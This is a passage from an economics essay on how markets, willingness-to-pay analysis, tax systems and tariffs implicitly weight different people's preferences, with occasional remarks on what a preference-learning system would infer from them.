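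Money provides another scale. Suppose A would pay up to 2,000 for the dam and B would pay up to 500 to prevent it. Comparing these sums assumes that a unit of money matters equally to both, which Greaves and Lederman call highly implausible. B may have offered less only because she has less money. Pivato notes that a wealthy minority can buy the policy it wants when willingness to pay decides the outcome. Money is also one of the forms of power the observer was trying to remove, so preferences measured in money still reflect unequal power.

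An observer can avoid relying on the collective decision by asking A and B in a survey how strongly they feel. The observer then has to assume that they use the answer scale in the same way, and that B hasn't already lowered her hopes to fit what she can get. Each person's individual choices can also help. In the noisily rational model that the household robot used, people choose more consistently when they care more. If A picks her preferred option 73% of the time and B picks hers 88% of the time, the model implies differences in utility of about 1 and 2, so B seems to care twice as much. But this follows only if both are equally prone to error, and B may care no more than A but be more attentive.

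A change in power, such as an extension of the vote, provides a more direct test, provided that preferences and everything else relevant stay the same. Suppose a reform makes B's weight four times as large relative to A's. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, they are now equal, the total falls to −0.5, and A and B stop building dams. This shows that power affects dams, but it doesn't show who had how much. If the weights were equal before, they are now 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the total is

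0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.32

so the building stops in this case as well. The reform can reveal how much relative power changed, but not the level from which it started. An observer who wants the level has to add an assumption, for example that power is equal once everyone has one vote.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prefer a rule that needs no common scale. Their planner chooses at random, with probabilities that match the average of the groups' choices. In their example, the planner picks *a* 60% of the time, however strongly anyone feels. They report that if every group has a positive weight, such a rule always achieves at least some fixed share of the best possible total utility, whereas adding up utilities on the wrong scales can do arbitrarily badly. The disadvantage is that the planner ignores strength of preference even when it is obvious, and in the example picks the less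 popular option 40% of the time.

### Fairness and political power in France and the United States

Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, try to estimate people's views of fair distribution separately from their political power. In their theory, each income group has a view of how much everyone's wellbeing should count, and each group has a political weight. The government combines these views into social weights, the welfare weights that guide its taxes. With two equally large groups, the social weight on the rich is proportional to

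(power of the rich × weight the rich give themselves) + (power of the poor × weight the poor give the rich)

Power and opinion appear here only multiplied together, as power and utility did for the dam. Neither can be worked out from the social weights alone, so Le Grand and colleagues take the political weights from other data.

They infer the social weights by assuming the government chose its taxes and public debt to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. As a simplified example, suppose redistribution doesn't reduce the total available to consume, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. A government that leaves one group with three times as much to consume as another acts as if the first group's utility counted three times as much. In reality redistribution can reduce the total, for example because people work less, and this explains part of the inequality that a government leaves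 in place.

Le Grand and colleagues' full model has ten levels of productivity, and people in it work, save and face uncertain earnings. They match it to average taxes in France and the United States from 1995 to 2007, when total taxes were 40% and 26% of GDP, and to household data from 2005 on how steeply labour taxes rise with income. This gives two equations for the social weights, and a third fixes their average. Three equations can't determine ten weights, so they assume that the weights follow a smooth curve with three parameters. The results were very similar when they instead chose the weights with the least spread that fitted the equations.

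A more important assumption is that everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption and hours of work. This rules out the possibility that rich people care more about consumption, so any difference inferred from the taxes counts as a difference in social weight.

For the United States, the estimated weights rise with productivity, so the highest earners count most. For France, the weights are lowest for people in the middle. The paper's introduction gives the highest French weight to low earners, but its detailed results give it to the most productive. In both countries, extra money for poor people still counts for more than the same amount for people in the middle, because the poor gain more utility from it.

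To see how much these weights matter, Le Grand and colleagues looked for the tax system that would bring American weights as close as possible to French ones. The Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100%, fell from 78% to 63%, below France's 68%. But public debt rose from 63% to 299% of GDP, and the tax rate on capital fell from 36% to 9%. Results this extreme are a reason not to use the model to guide policy. The weights also depend on how patient people are in the model. When the Americans became as patient as the French, the weights on low earners rose slightly, although no tax had changed.

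Some independent evidence supports a difference in values. Le Grand and colleagues cite experiments by Almås and others in which participants divided money between strangers, and Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians did. These experiments didn't include France, but they measure opinions without relying on the tax system.

Le Grand and colleagues base political weights on turnout by income in the 2008 American and 2007 French presidential elections. They assume that a group 1.5 times as likely to vote as another has 1.5 times the political weight. Turnout rises with income in both countries. This measure leaves out lobbying and donations, which probably favour the rich further. The paper considers donations, but French donations are too small for a useful comparison.

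The last step is to estimate each group's view of every other group. This means finding 100 numbers from ten social weights, so Le Grand and colleagues choose the views that are closest to pure self-interest and still produce those social weights. The weight that one group gives another then works out as

(its own political weight ÷ a constant) × (the other group's social weight − 1)

They conclude that the American middle class mostly favours people with higher incomes, while the French middle class mostly favours people with lower incomes. But this formula gives every group's view of the others the same shape as the social weights. If American taxes favour high earners, poor Americans will appear to favour high earners too, whatever they think.

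Their definition of self-interest also means that unequal power alone can never explain unequal social weights. The definition assumes that a group with half the political weight of an equally large group cares twice as much about itself. Power and strength of preference therefore cancel, and purely self-interested groups always produce equal social weights.

An invented case shows how far this can mislead. The rich and the poor are equally large groups, and each cares only about itself, equally strongly, but the rich have a political weight of 1.4 and the poor 0.6. The social weights are then also 1.4 and 0.6. Even with the correct political weights, the formula implies that the poor give the rich a weight of about 0.2 and that the rich give the poor a weight of about −0.5, as if the rich wished the poor harm. In fact, neither group cares about the other at all. Le Grand and colleagues state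 their assumptions and explain that they adopt them because they lack data on individual views. Surveys that asked each income group directly about fair distribution could replace this last step.

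## Do markets give more weight to the preferences of the rich?

Under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, as Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. Each person's weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, which is how much one more unit of money adds to her wellbeing. An extra dollar usually adds less for someone who already has many, so the rich get larger weights.

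### How the theorem works

People in Negishi's model own goods and shares in firms, and they buy the best bundle they can afford at prices none of them can influence. He assumes that more is always better, that extra units of a good never add more utility than earlier ones, and that firms don't become more productive just by growing. He also assumes that everyone starts with some of every good.

The proof starts from arbitrary weights and finds the allocation of goods that maximises the weighted sum. Each good's price is the amount that one more unit would add to this sum. At these prices, some people's bundles cost more than their income and other people's cost less. Lowering the weights of the first group and raising those of the second brings spending closer to income. Negishi shows that for some set of weights everyone's budget balances, and the allocation is then a market equilibrium.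 Someone who owns little can balance her budget only if her weight is small.

DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gives a short argument for why the weights are inverse to marginal utility. Suppose someone moves a tiny amount of money from A to B. If this raised the weighted sum, the market outcome wouldn't have been the maximum, and the same goes for a transfer from B to A. So the transfer must leave the sum unchanged, which means that

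w_A × (A's marginal utility of income) = w_B × (B's marginal utility of income)

Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by consumption, and each person's weight is proportional to her consumption. The table uses invented figures.

| | Consumption per year | Utility from one more dollar | Weight | Weight × utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100,000 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1 |
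| B | $1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose a dollar does B, who is poor, 100 times as much good as it does A, who is rich. If gains are added up in dollars, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, so a given gain in wellbeing counts 100 times as much if it goes to A.

The factor of 100 depends on the logarithm. If marginal utility fell with the square of consumption, A would count 10,000 times as much as B, and if it didn't fall at all, they would count equally. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) offers some support for the logarithm from psychology. According to Weber's law, the smallest change a person notices is proportional to the amount already there. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. Argenziano and Gilboa adopt the economist Francis Edgeworth's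 1881 suggestion that one just noticeable step should count equally for everyone. With this unit, and assuming that people are equally sensitive to some basic good, they find that the market weights people in proportion to their wealth.

Their unit is one answer to the previous section's problem of finding a common scale, but it isn't neutral. In their example, two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur gets the better bottle because she notices more steps between the two, and she probably notices more because she has already drunk a lot of good wine. Without some common scale, the theorem doesn't show that the rich count for more.

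### Does trade cause the inequality?

Argenziano and Gilboa attribute the unequal weights to what people owned before they traded. In their example of an economy whose only good is money, nobody has a reason to trade, but the weights still follow wealth. Trade makes both parties better off by their own standards, so Argenziano and Gilboa criticize competitive markets for leaving inequality in place, not for creating it. They also show that any set of positive weights corresponds to some starting distribution of goods. A society could therefore, in principle, get whichever positive weights it wanted in the market outcome by redistributing ownership first.

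I think this is right about trade, but it doesn't help someone who wants to infer values from the result. A learner that treats a market economy as the work of one person will recover a blend of preferences in which people count roughly in proportion to their money, however they got it. Even that is true only where the theorem's assumptions hold. Hammond (1997) mentions the usual exceptions of barriers to competition, missing markets and poor information, and pollution is another. In such cases the outcome may be inefficient, like the fishers' empty sea, and then no weighting of people's preferences fits it.

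### Prices also reflect costs

Economists who defend markets point out that prices carry information about much more than what the rich want. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives the example of tin. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and buyers around the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. No planner could easily collect this knowledge, and it is useful to poor buyers as well as rich ones.

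How much incomes distort a price depends on supply. If bakers compete and every loaf costs $2 to make, bread will sell for about $2 in both rich and poor towns, though incomes will affect how many loaves people buy. The supply of seafront land is fixed, so its price depends on how much the richest bidders will pay. A learner could use the price of bread to work out what bread costs to make. But the quantity sold would mislead it about how much people want bread, because hungry people who don't have $2 can't buy any.

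### Adding up willingness to pay

Economists often judge a policy by asking how much each person would pay for it, or to avoid it, and adding up the answers. This method gives people the same weights as markets do. For a small change, a person's willingness to pay is roughly her gain in utility divided by her marginal utility of income. With logarithmic utility, that equals her gain in utility multiplied by her consumption.

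Suppose a town can afford only one of two projects. The first would benefit A as much as a 1% rise in consumption, a utility gain of 0.01. The second would benefit B as much as a 65% rise, a gain of 0.5. B's gain is fifty times as large, but A would pay up to $995 for her project and B only $393 for hers, so the town would choose the first project if it went by willingness to pay.

The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers. If A paid B $700, both would be better off than with B's project. This test, called the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, doesn't require A to pay, and if she doesn't, she gets her project and B gets nothing. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, show that applying the criterion with unadjusted dollars amounts to maximising a sum with Negishi's weights. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment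 models*, describes climate models whose designers deliberately included such weights, and quotes one modeller who interpreted them as regions' "dollar voting rights".

The effect is starkest when analysts put a monetary value on deaths. Richer people will pay more to reduce a small risk of dying, so analysts who simply add up what people would pay value richer people's lives more highly. In 1995, a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a premature death in a developed country at ten times one in a developing country. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the proposal was dropped during the review.

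Bressler and Heal think higher values for the rich can be justified in two cases. In the first, the people who benefit from a policy also pay for it. If a poor town had to buy as much safety as a rich one would choose, it might give up food or schooling that it valued more. In the second, the losers are compensated, for example through taxes. Neither case fits climate change, because Americans get the energy from the fuel they burn, and nobody compensates people in Niger for the resulting deaths.

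American and British government analysts don't rely entirely on each person's willingness to pay. They assign the same average value to preventing any premature death in their own country, whether the person is rich or poor. But American analysts still count most other costs and benefits in dollars that aren't weighted by income.

### What weights does consumer surplus imply?

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. In an example from the Sloan Foundation, three people buy a $20 book for which each would have paid $40, so the surplus is 3 × $20 = $60. Affluent people tend to be willing to pay more because money matters less to them, so the same increase in wellbeing adds more to the surplus if it goes to them.

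Maximising economic surplus is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, unless the policy comes with transfers of its own. The Sloan Foundation funded the economist Matthew Backus to calculate these weights. He and Jett Pettus work out the assumptions under which consumers' choices reveal the weights, then estimate them from purchases of milk in American shops in 2018, according to the programme for *Market Power and Inequality*, a 2025 American Economic Association conference session. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey report that the main finding of a 2024 version of this work, by Backus and co-authors, is that high-income people get higher weights.

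This finding is about a criterion that economists use, and it would hold even if real milk prices were set quite differently. It also depends on the assumptions, for the reasons in the previous section. Economists using such models usually infer a household's weight from how strongly it responds to prices. A household that keeps buying the same milk after a price rise appears to have a low marginal utility of money, and so gets a high weight. But it might just be too busy to compare prices.

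Kunal Sangani presented evidence at the same American Economic Association session that suggests the value of people's time does affect the prices they pay. He found that retail markups, the gap between a product's price and its cost to the shop, are 15 percentage points higher for high-income households than for low-income ones. About half of this difference is between customers of the same shop. A model in which people with more valuable time search less for bargains can explain the pattern.

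Sangani also found that households with the same income pay higher markups when they shop in richer areas. Poor people with rich neighbours therefore pay more too, so higher markups for the rich are less of a correction in favour of the poor than they might seem.

Critics have applied the argument to competition law, where American courts and regulators often judge mergers by their effect on consumers. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) argue in *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot* that the surplus theory behind this practice is inconsistent and biased towards wealthy individuals and corporations. The bias matters more when a merger benefits one group at another's expense than when it raises the price of something everyone buys, which hurts rich and poor buyers alike.

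Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend looking at the median gain alongside the average. Suppose a policy is worth $1,000 to one household and costs each of four others $100. The average household gains $120, but the median household loses $100. They show that in a common model of demand, the median can be systematically lower than the average when the price of a very popular product rises. Using the median reduces the influence of a few people willing to pay a lot, but it also doesn't reflect how much the minority cares.

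### Which medicines do companies develop?

Negishi's theorem takes the list of products as given and assumes that firms don't become more productive by growing. It therefore leaves out research, which a company pays for once and can then use to sell any number of units. Incomes can matter even more for products that need research, because a product that wouldn't earn back its research costs may never be developed. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop. One million patients who can each pay $1,000 above the cost of manufacture would bring in $1 billion. Ten million patients who can each pay $10 above that cost would bring in only $100 million, so a company would develop a drug for the first group but not the second.

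Trouiller, Olliaro, Torreele and colleagues (2002), in *Drug development for neglected diseases*, counted the drugs with new active ingredients that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 of the 1,393 drugs, about 1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft, Some and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases*, did a similar count for 2000 to 2011. They found that 37 of 850 new products, or 4%, were for neglected diseases, but most of these were new uses or formulations of existing drugs. Only four of the 336 drugs with new active ingredients were for neglected diseases, again about 1%. A learner that inferred what people want from the medicines that exist would greatly underestimate how much people want treatments for diseases like sleeping sickness.

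These counts don't prove that money is the reason. Some tropical diseases may be harder to treat, and others already have cheap remedies that fail to reach patients. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) provides better evidence on the cause. The study used changes in the age structure of the American population, which shift demand for different kinds of drugs for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. When the potential market for a type of drug grew, many more new drugs of that type appeared. The study covers only one rich country, but it supports the view that drug companies choose which drugs to develop based on expected sales.

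Governments and charities fill part of the gap. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative worked with Sanofi on fexinidazole, a pill for sleeping sickness that regulators first approved in 2018. Public and charitable money also helped pay for the malaria vaccines that the World Health Organization recommended in 2021 and 2023. In the early 2020s, the G-FINDER survey put worldwide spending on research into neglected diseases at about $4 billion a year, mostly from governments and charities. The drug industry spent more than $200 billion a year on research of all kinds.

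Public research has a similar problem. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the worldwide burden of 111 medical conditions, measured in years of healthy life lost, with the number of medical articles about each. Conditions with a larger global burden got slightly fewer articles, but within countries, clinical trials followed the local burden of disease quite closely. Rich countries do most of the research and their people suffer from different diseases, so researchers can respond sensibly to local needs and still neglect the needs of most of the world.

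Medicines developed for the rich can also become cheap. Médecins Sans Frontières found that the price of a year's HIV treatment fell from more than $10,000 in 2000 to about $100 by the mid-2010s, mainly because generic manufacturers entered the market. This greatly benefited poor patients, although many people died before the price fell. Companies had a reason to develop the drugs because there was demand from HIV patients in rich countries. Sleeping sickness has almost no patients in rich countries, so companies did not develop an expensive drug for it that could later become cheap.

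### Mass markets and groceries

Weights add up across people, so the poor can outweigh the rich if enough of them want the same thing. In the example with logarithmic utility, a thousand people consuming $1,000 each have ten times the combined weight of one person consuming $100,000. Companies have good reason to serve such groups if they can keep costs low. O'Connell, Smith and Thomassen (2026) studied the growth of discount supermarkets in Britain between 2002 and 2021. Using breakfast cereals as a test case, they estimate that the discounters lowered prices and increased consumer surplus, especially for households near the new shops.

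Even in mass markets, the rich can benefit more than the poor from new products. Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019) used records of American retail purchases from 2004 to 2015, and found that prices rose about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Over ten years, this gap adds up to about 7%. Companies had introduced more new products in the categories that richer households buy, and the extra competition held down the prices of existing products in those categories.

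Jaravel tested whether demand was the cause by using population changes that enlarged some groups of shoppers. Products that those groups bought attracted more innovation, and their relative prices fell. As incomes at the top grew, the same process drew new products towards the rich, and he estimates that it explains most of the difference in inflation. Rich households can still pay the higher markups that Sangani found, even while their prices rise more slowly. Jaravel's main data cover groceries and similar goods, so they can't show whether the gap is as large for housing or health care. A price index that counted every household equally, instead of every dollar, would give more weight to the faster inflation that poorer households faced.

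## Whom do existing taxes and tariffs favour?

Economists usually infer from income taxes that the government values an extra dollar more for people with little or no income than for the rich, although it sometimes values one more for people in the middle than for low earners. The values inferred from American tariffs depend mostly on the industry people work in, and are highest for workers in clothing, vehicles and metals. To infer these values, called welfare weights, economists assume that the government chose the best policy for some set of weights, then work backwards from the policy to the weights. This inverse-optimum method is the closest existing work to status-quo inference on real institutions, with the tax code in place of the room and the government in place of Alice.

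### The logic of one tax bracket

Suppose a top tax bracket starts at $100,000, the rate is 50%, and the people in it earn $150,000 on average. If the government raised the rate to 51% and nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay an extra 1% of the $50,000 above the threshold, or $500.

But she would now keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less, so she might work less or find ways to report less income. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in income when the share people keep changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.2, her income falls by 0.4%, or $600, and the government loses about half of that in tax. The rise brings in about $500 − $300 = $200. It costs her about $500, because she was almost indifferent about doing the work she gives up.

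If 50% is really the best rate, the government must be indifferent about a small change. It must therefore value $500 for the top earner as much as $200 of revenue, which gives her a weight of 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, use the general formula:

weight = 1 − a × e × τ / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the tax rate, e is the elasticity, and a is average income in the bracket divided by the average amount above the threshold. The table keeps a at 3, as in the example, and varies τ and e.

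| Top tax rate | Weight if e = 0.1 | Weight if e = 0.2 | Weight if e = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 91% | −2.0 | −5.1 | −8.1 |

A negative weight means that a lower rate would bring in more revenue, so a tax cut would benefit both the top earner and the treasury. No Pareto efficient policy has this property. When economists find a negative weight, either they have the elasticity wrong or the government didn't choose efficiently.

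These weights apply to dollars, not wellbeing. A tax system can therefore give more weight to a dollar for the poor than to a dollar for the rich and still give more weight to the wellbeing of the rich, as Le Grand and colleagues found for the United States.

### Income taxes in Sweden

Bastani and Lundberg estimated weights for Sweden from 1971 to 2012, using tax records for about 300,000 people a year. To keep the calculation manageable, they applied the tax rules for single people without children. In 1982 the effective top rate, including consumption tax and payroll taxes, reached 91%.

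With an elasticity of 0.2, the weight on top earners was negative in every year, ranging from −6 to −0.2 and staying just above −1 from the early 1990s. With an elasticity of 0.1, it was positive in the later part of the period. Bastani and Lundberg suggest several explanations for the negative weights. Politicians may not have understood the trade-off, or may have been unwilling to cut taxes for a benefit that would take years to arrive. They may also have valued a narrow spread of incomes enough to give up revenue for it. In that case, the weight on the rich is negative because other people care about inequality, a concern that a sum of individual gains leaves out.

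Among people with jobs, the weights usually rose with income up to about the 40th or 50th percentile and then fell. This is surprising if the government aimed to help the poorest workers. Bastani and Lundberg leave open whether politicians wanted to support the middle class or to win over the median voter, the person in the middle of the political range whose vote can decide an election.

People without work had much higher weights, between 1.6 and 3.3, compared with a population average of 1. But this is partly a result of the method, which calculates workers' weights from the taxes they pay, then gives non-workers whatever weight brings the average to 1. When higher marginal tax rates in the 1970s lowered workers' weights, the weight of non-workers had to rise. Bastani and Lundberg also count anyone who earns less than the welfare benefit as a non-worker, a group that in some years included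 more than a third of the sample.

### Other tax systems

The weight on the poorest households is similarly high in Germany. Isaak and Jessen (2026), in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, estimate that an extra euro for households in the poorest tenth counts about three times as much as one for the median household. They found the same ratio in an earlier version, *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System* (2024). The weights generally fall as income rises, but not at every step.

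Isaak and Jessen simulate small tax cuts for each income group and calculate what it costs the government to make that group one euro better off. They treat this cost as the group's weight, reasoning that a government wouldn't pay three euros to deliver one unless it valued the recipient's euro that highly. At low to middle incomes, couples get much higher weights than singles because a tax cut at those incomes leads some better-off couples, particularly second earners, to work less, which makes the cut expensive. Couples could therefore get a high weight even if no politician meant to favour them. The comparison between couples and singles changed materially when Isaak and Jessen used a standard model that restricts how people can respond to taxes.

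*Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2012) found that the weight on the richest taxpayers in France could be negative under some plausible assumptions about how much people respond to taxes. *Revealing Values* (Embree, 2023) calculated weights for every American state, using sales and property taxes as well as income taxes. The weights differed substantially between states, didn't fall steadily with income, and fell very little above $100,000.

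The Netherlands allows a comparison between political parties. Before each national election, as Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) explain in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, all the major parties give detailed tax and benefit proposals to the official economic forecaster, the CPB. In the published version, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, found that every party's proposals gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. (The 2016 version put the weight on the rich slightly below zero.)

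Every party's weights also stayed very close to those of the existing tax system. If the weights measured what each party thought was fair, those of left-wing and right-wing parties should differ much more. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the pattern to political considerations. In the 2016 version, they argued that these considerations also explain why middle-income groups can lower their own taxes at the expense of both the poor and the rich.

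These results conflict with the simple thesis that institutions give people weight in proportion to their wealth. In a market, a dollar counts the same whoever has it, but the German system gives an extra euro for a poor household about three times as much weight as one for a median household. The Dutch and Swedish weights on the rich are close to zero or negative. But the people with the least income don't always get the most weight, and low-paid workers in Sweden did worse than both non-workers and the middle class.

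### What do tariffs add?

An income tax generally treats a nurse and a garment worker with the same income alike. A tariff can favour one of them. A tax on imported shirts raises the price of shirts, which helps people in the American clothing industry and costs everyone else who buys clothes. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, use this to estimate the weights that would explain American tariffs in 2017, before the large increases that began in 2018. A high tariff on a product is evidence of a high weight on the people whom more imports of that product would hurt. Leaving out motives other than redistribution, their formula for the tariff on a product is

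tariff = − sum, over all people, of (weight × effect of extra imports on that person's real income, relative to the average effect)

Suppose that one more dollar of imported shirts lowers the clothing industry's income by 10 cents relative to the average and raises everyone else's by 10 cents in total. If every weight is 1, the gains and losses cancel and the best tariff is zero. If people in the clothing industry have a weight of 2, the formula gives

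−(2 × (−0.10) + 1 × 0.10) = 0.10

or a tariff of 10%. With a weight of 3, it would be 20%. Someone who sees the tariff and knows the effects can run this calculation backwards.

One tariff isn't enough in practice, because governments also have other reasons for tariffs. A large country can sometimes use them to improve the prices at which it trades, and some imports may cause harms such as pollution. Adão and colleagues therefore run a regression to find the weights that best fit 71,689 tariffs, each on one product from one country. A person's weight is the sum of one component for their sector of the economy and another for their state.

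The estimates of these effects come from a model of the American economy, because nobody can observe what one more shirt from Vietnam does to incomes in Ohio. The model's predictions for the 2018–19 trade war with China didn't differ significantly from the changes in earnings that followed. This is a fairly weak test because it could have missed quite large mistakes. The relationship between tariffs and earnings was 1.0 in the data and 1.3 in the model, but the difference had a standard error of 0.45.

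### Who benefits from American tariffs?

Most people have similar weights, but a small group has much higher ones. An extra dollar for the person at the 90th percentile of the weights counts as much as $1.17 for the person at the 10th. At the 99th percentile, it counts as much as $1.91. People who work in clothing, vehicles and metals, who make up 0.7% of American employment, have an average weight 138% above the national average. In the clothing industry, the weight is almost five times the average.

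States matter much less, as the three highest weights, those of Florida, Vermont and Wyoming, are only 7.5% above the national average. Redistribution explains 32% of the variation in tariffs between products, and 29 of those percentage points come from differences between sectors. The other 68% comes from other motives, errors and anything else the regression leaves out.

To estimate how much the favoured groups gain, Adão and colleagues simulated tariffs with the same average level but without the redistribution. Among people in industries that face foreign competition, those at the 99th percentile gain $2,814 a year from the redistributive part of the tariffs and those at the 95th gain $1,700, while those at the 10th lose $624.

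Adão and colleagues then compared two explanations for the weights, that industries get protection by lobbying and that presidential candidates court voters in swing states, where elections are close. They sorted industries by spending per worker on trade lobbying between 2000 and 2016. The high spenders were clothing, chemicals, electronics, oil and coal products, and primary metals. On average, people in these industries had about twice the weight of people in others, and lobbying explained about a fifth of the variation. People in swing states had a weight only 0.03 higher, which was not statistically significant.

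This suggests that organisation can matter more than wealth, since few people would call the clothing industry America's richest. But the evidence on lobbying has limits. The regression covers 1,033 combinations of state and sector, but lobbying varies only between 22 sectors, so there is less independent evidence than the number of observations suggests. The vehicle industry has the second-highest sector weight but isn't among the high spenders on lobbying. And a correlation can't show that lobbying caused the tariffs, because an industry that fears foreign competition has a reason to lobby, and politicians may have their own reasons to protect it.

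The estimates also don't separate workers from owners, because Adão and colleagues measure an industry's earnings by its total value added, which includes both wages and profits. They can show that tariffs favour the clothing industry, but not whether politicians meant to help its workers or its owners.

### How much do countries count foreigners?

In *A World Trading System For Whom?*, the same economists (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) also estimate how much countries weigh each other's incomes. They study tariffs in 2001 among 28 trading partners: the European Union, 26 other economies and the rest of the world as a group. When a large country taxes imports, it buys less from abroad, which lowers foreign incomes and improves its own terms of trade. A country that cared only about itself would take advantage of this, and in their model the median tariff for such a country is 45%.

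Real tariffs are mostly much lower than the selfish level, and the weight a country gives foreigners can be inferred from the gap. If, for simplicity, no other country has tariffs, a country that gives every foreigner a weight of 0.75 would set each tariff at a quarter of the selfish level, or about 11% instead of 45%.

The average estimated weight is 0.75, so countries act as if a dollar for a foreigner were worth 25% less than a dollar for a resident. The average ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 in the robustness checks, depending on the specification. The lowest individual weights were India's on Thailand and China, at 0.23 and 0.24. Countries gave slightly lower weights to poorer partners, after allowing for distance, population and trade agreements. A partner with a tenth of the income per person got a weight about 0.06 lower.

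Countries that give high weights also tend to receive them, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with only 0.20 for average tariffs. This reciprocity remains after controlling for membership of the World Trade Organization and for preferential trade deals, so formal agreements don't fully explain it. The average weight rose to about 0.88 by 2019.

A learner that treated each country as a person might conclude that countries care about foreigners almost as much as about their own residents. Adão and colleagues call the weights "as-if" altruism because fear of retaliation would produce the same tariffs. They calculate that every country in the sample would lose income if it and its partners stopped giving weight to each other's residents, with a median loss of 1.9%. A country that could do little to hurt its partners might get a low weight even if they wished it well.

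The global tariffs also fail a test of Pareto efficiency. Suppose two countries each give the other a weight of 0.75. At the tariffs they have chosen, a small cut that costs one country 75 cents benefits the other by a dollar. If both make such a cut, each gains 25 cents. Countries also disagree about the relative weights of third countries, which leaves room for further trades of this kind. Adão and colleagues formally reject efficiency for every exporter they tested, but the gains from fixing this may be small. They estimate that moving from the 2001 tariffs to free trade would raise the median country's income by only 0.1%.

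### Does the method measure what governments want?

The study of American tariffs assumes that the tariffs are Pareto efficient among Americans. This is consistent with tariffs being inefficient between countries, because each country sets its own tariffs, while a single government sets all of America's. Adão and colleagues point out that many theories of politics predict efficiency within a country, whether parties compete for votes or industries compete for influence, since a party or lobby would forgo support if it missed a change that helped some people and hurt none.

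All their estimated weights are positive, as efficiency requires, but inefficient tariffs could also produce positive weights. For example, they suggest that farmers might prefer a tariff to cash because it keeps more people in farming, and so preserves the farm vote in future elections. Part of the weight on farmers would then reflect the value of future power rather than the value placed on giving them an extra dollar now. If policy is inefficient enough, no weights can explain it, as in the example of the fishers' empty sea.

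The estimates held up well under other changes. Adão and colleagues tried twelve alternative specifications, which allowed for things like subsidies, income taxes and trade rules, and the resulting weights always had a correlation of at least 0.81 with the originals. One specification used only the 3.6% of tariffs that no trade agreement seemed to constrain.

Beliefs are a harder problem, because governments choose policies based on the effects they expect. Two politicians with identical values will choose different top tax rates if one expects high earners to respond strongly and the other doesn't. Bastani and Lundberg therefore looked up the elasticities in Swedish government reports. A committee that prepared the 1991 tax reform settled on 0.25 to 0.3, while the finance ministry assumed 0.05 to 0.15 for hours of work in a 2009 report. Compared with the main estimate of 0.2, the first range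 would make the weights on top earners more negative, and the second could make some of them positive. Politicians may also exaggerate an elasticity to justify a tax cut they want for other reasons.

### Should anyone use these weights to judge policy?

An economist who evaluates a new road or tax has to decide how much weight to give gains to different people. The economist can use the weights implied by existing taxes instead of imposing their own values. An elected legislature set those taxes, and it arguably has a better claim than an economist to decide how much each person's gains should count.

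*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) gives a different argument that doesn't rely on the government's judgement. Its weights measure what it costs the government to give a dollar to people at each income level, which varies because taxes change behaviour. In the bracket example, giving top earners $500 through a lower rate would cost the government only $200. Hendren estimates from American tax returns that making taxes less progressive could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 for the rich.

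Suppose a town must choose between a project worth $1,000 to the poor and one worth $1,300 to the rich. With a ratio of 1.5, the government could choose the first project and then adjust taxes so that the poor ended where they started and the rich gained $1,500. The rich would prefer this to the second project, and the poor would be no worse off. The first project is therefore more efficient, although the second is worth more in unweighted dollars. If the second were worth $2,500 to the rich, it would be the more efficient one, because the rich could compensate the poor and still gain.

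An earlier draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren, 2019), argues that this justifies using the weights even for someone who disagrees with the tax schedule. The argument is good if the government actually makes the tax adjustment. If it doesn't, the losers go uncompensated, which is the usual problem with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. Hendren's weights, applied to incomes over time, suggest that American economic growth was 15–20% lower than GDP indicates, because inequality rose.

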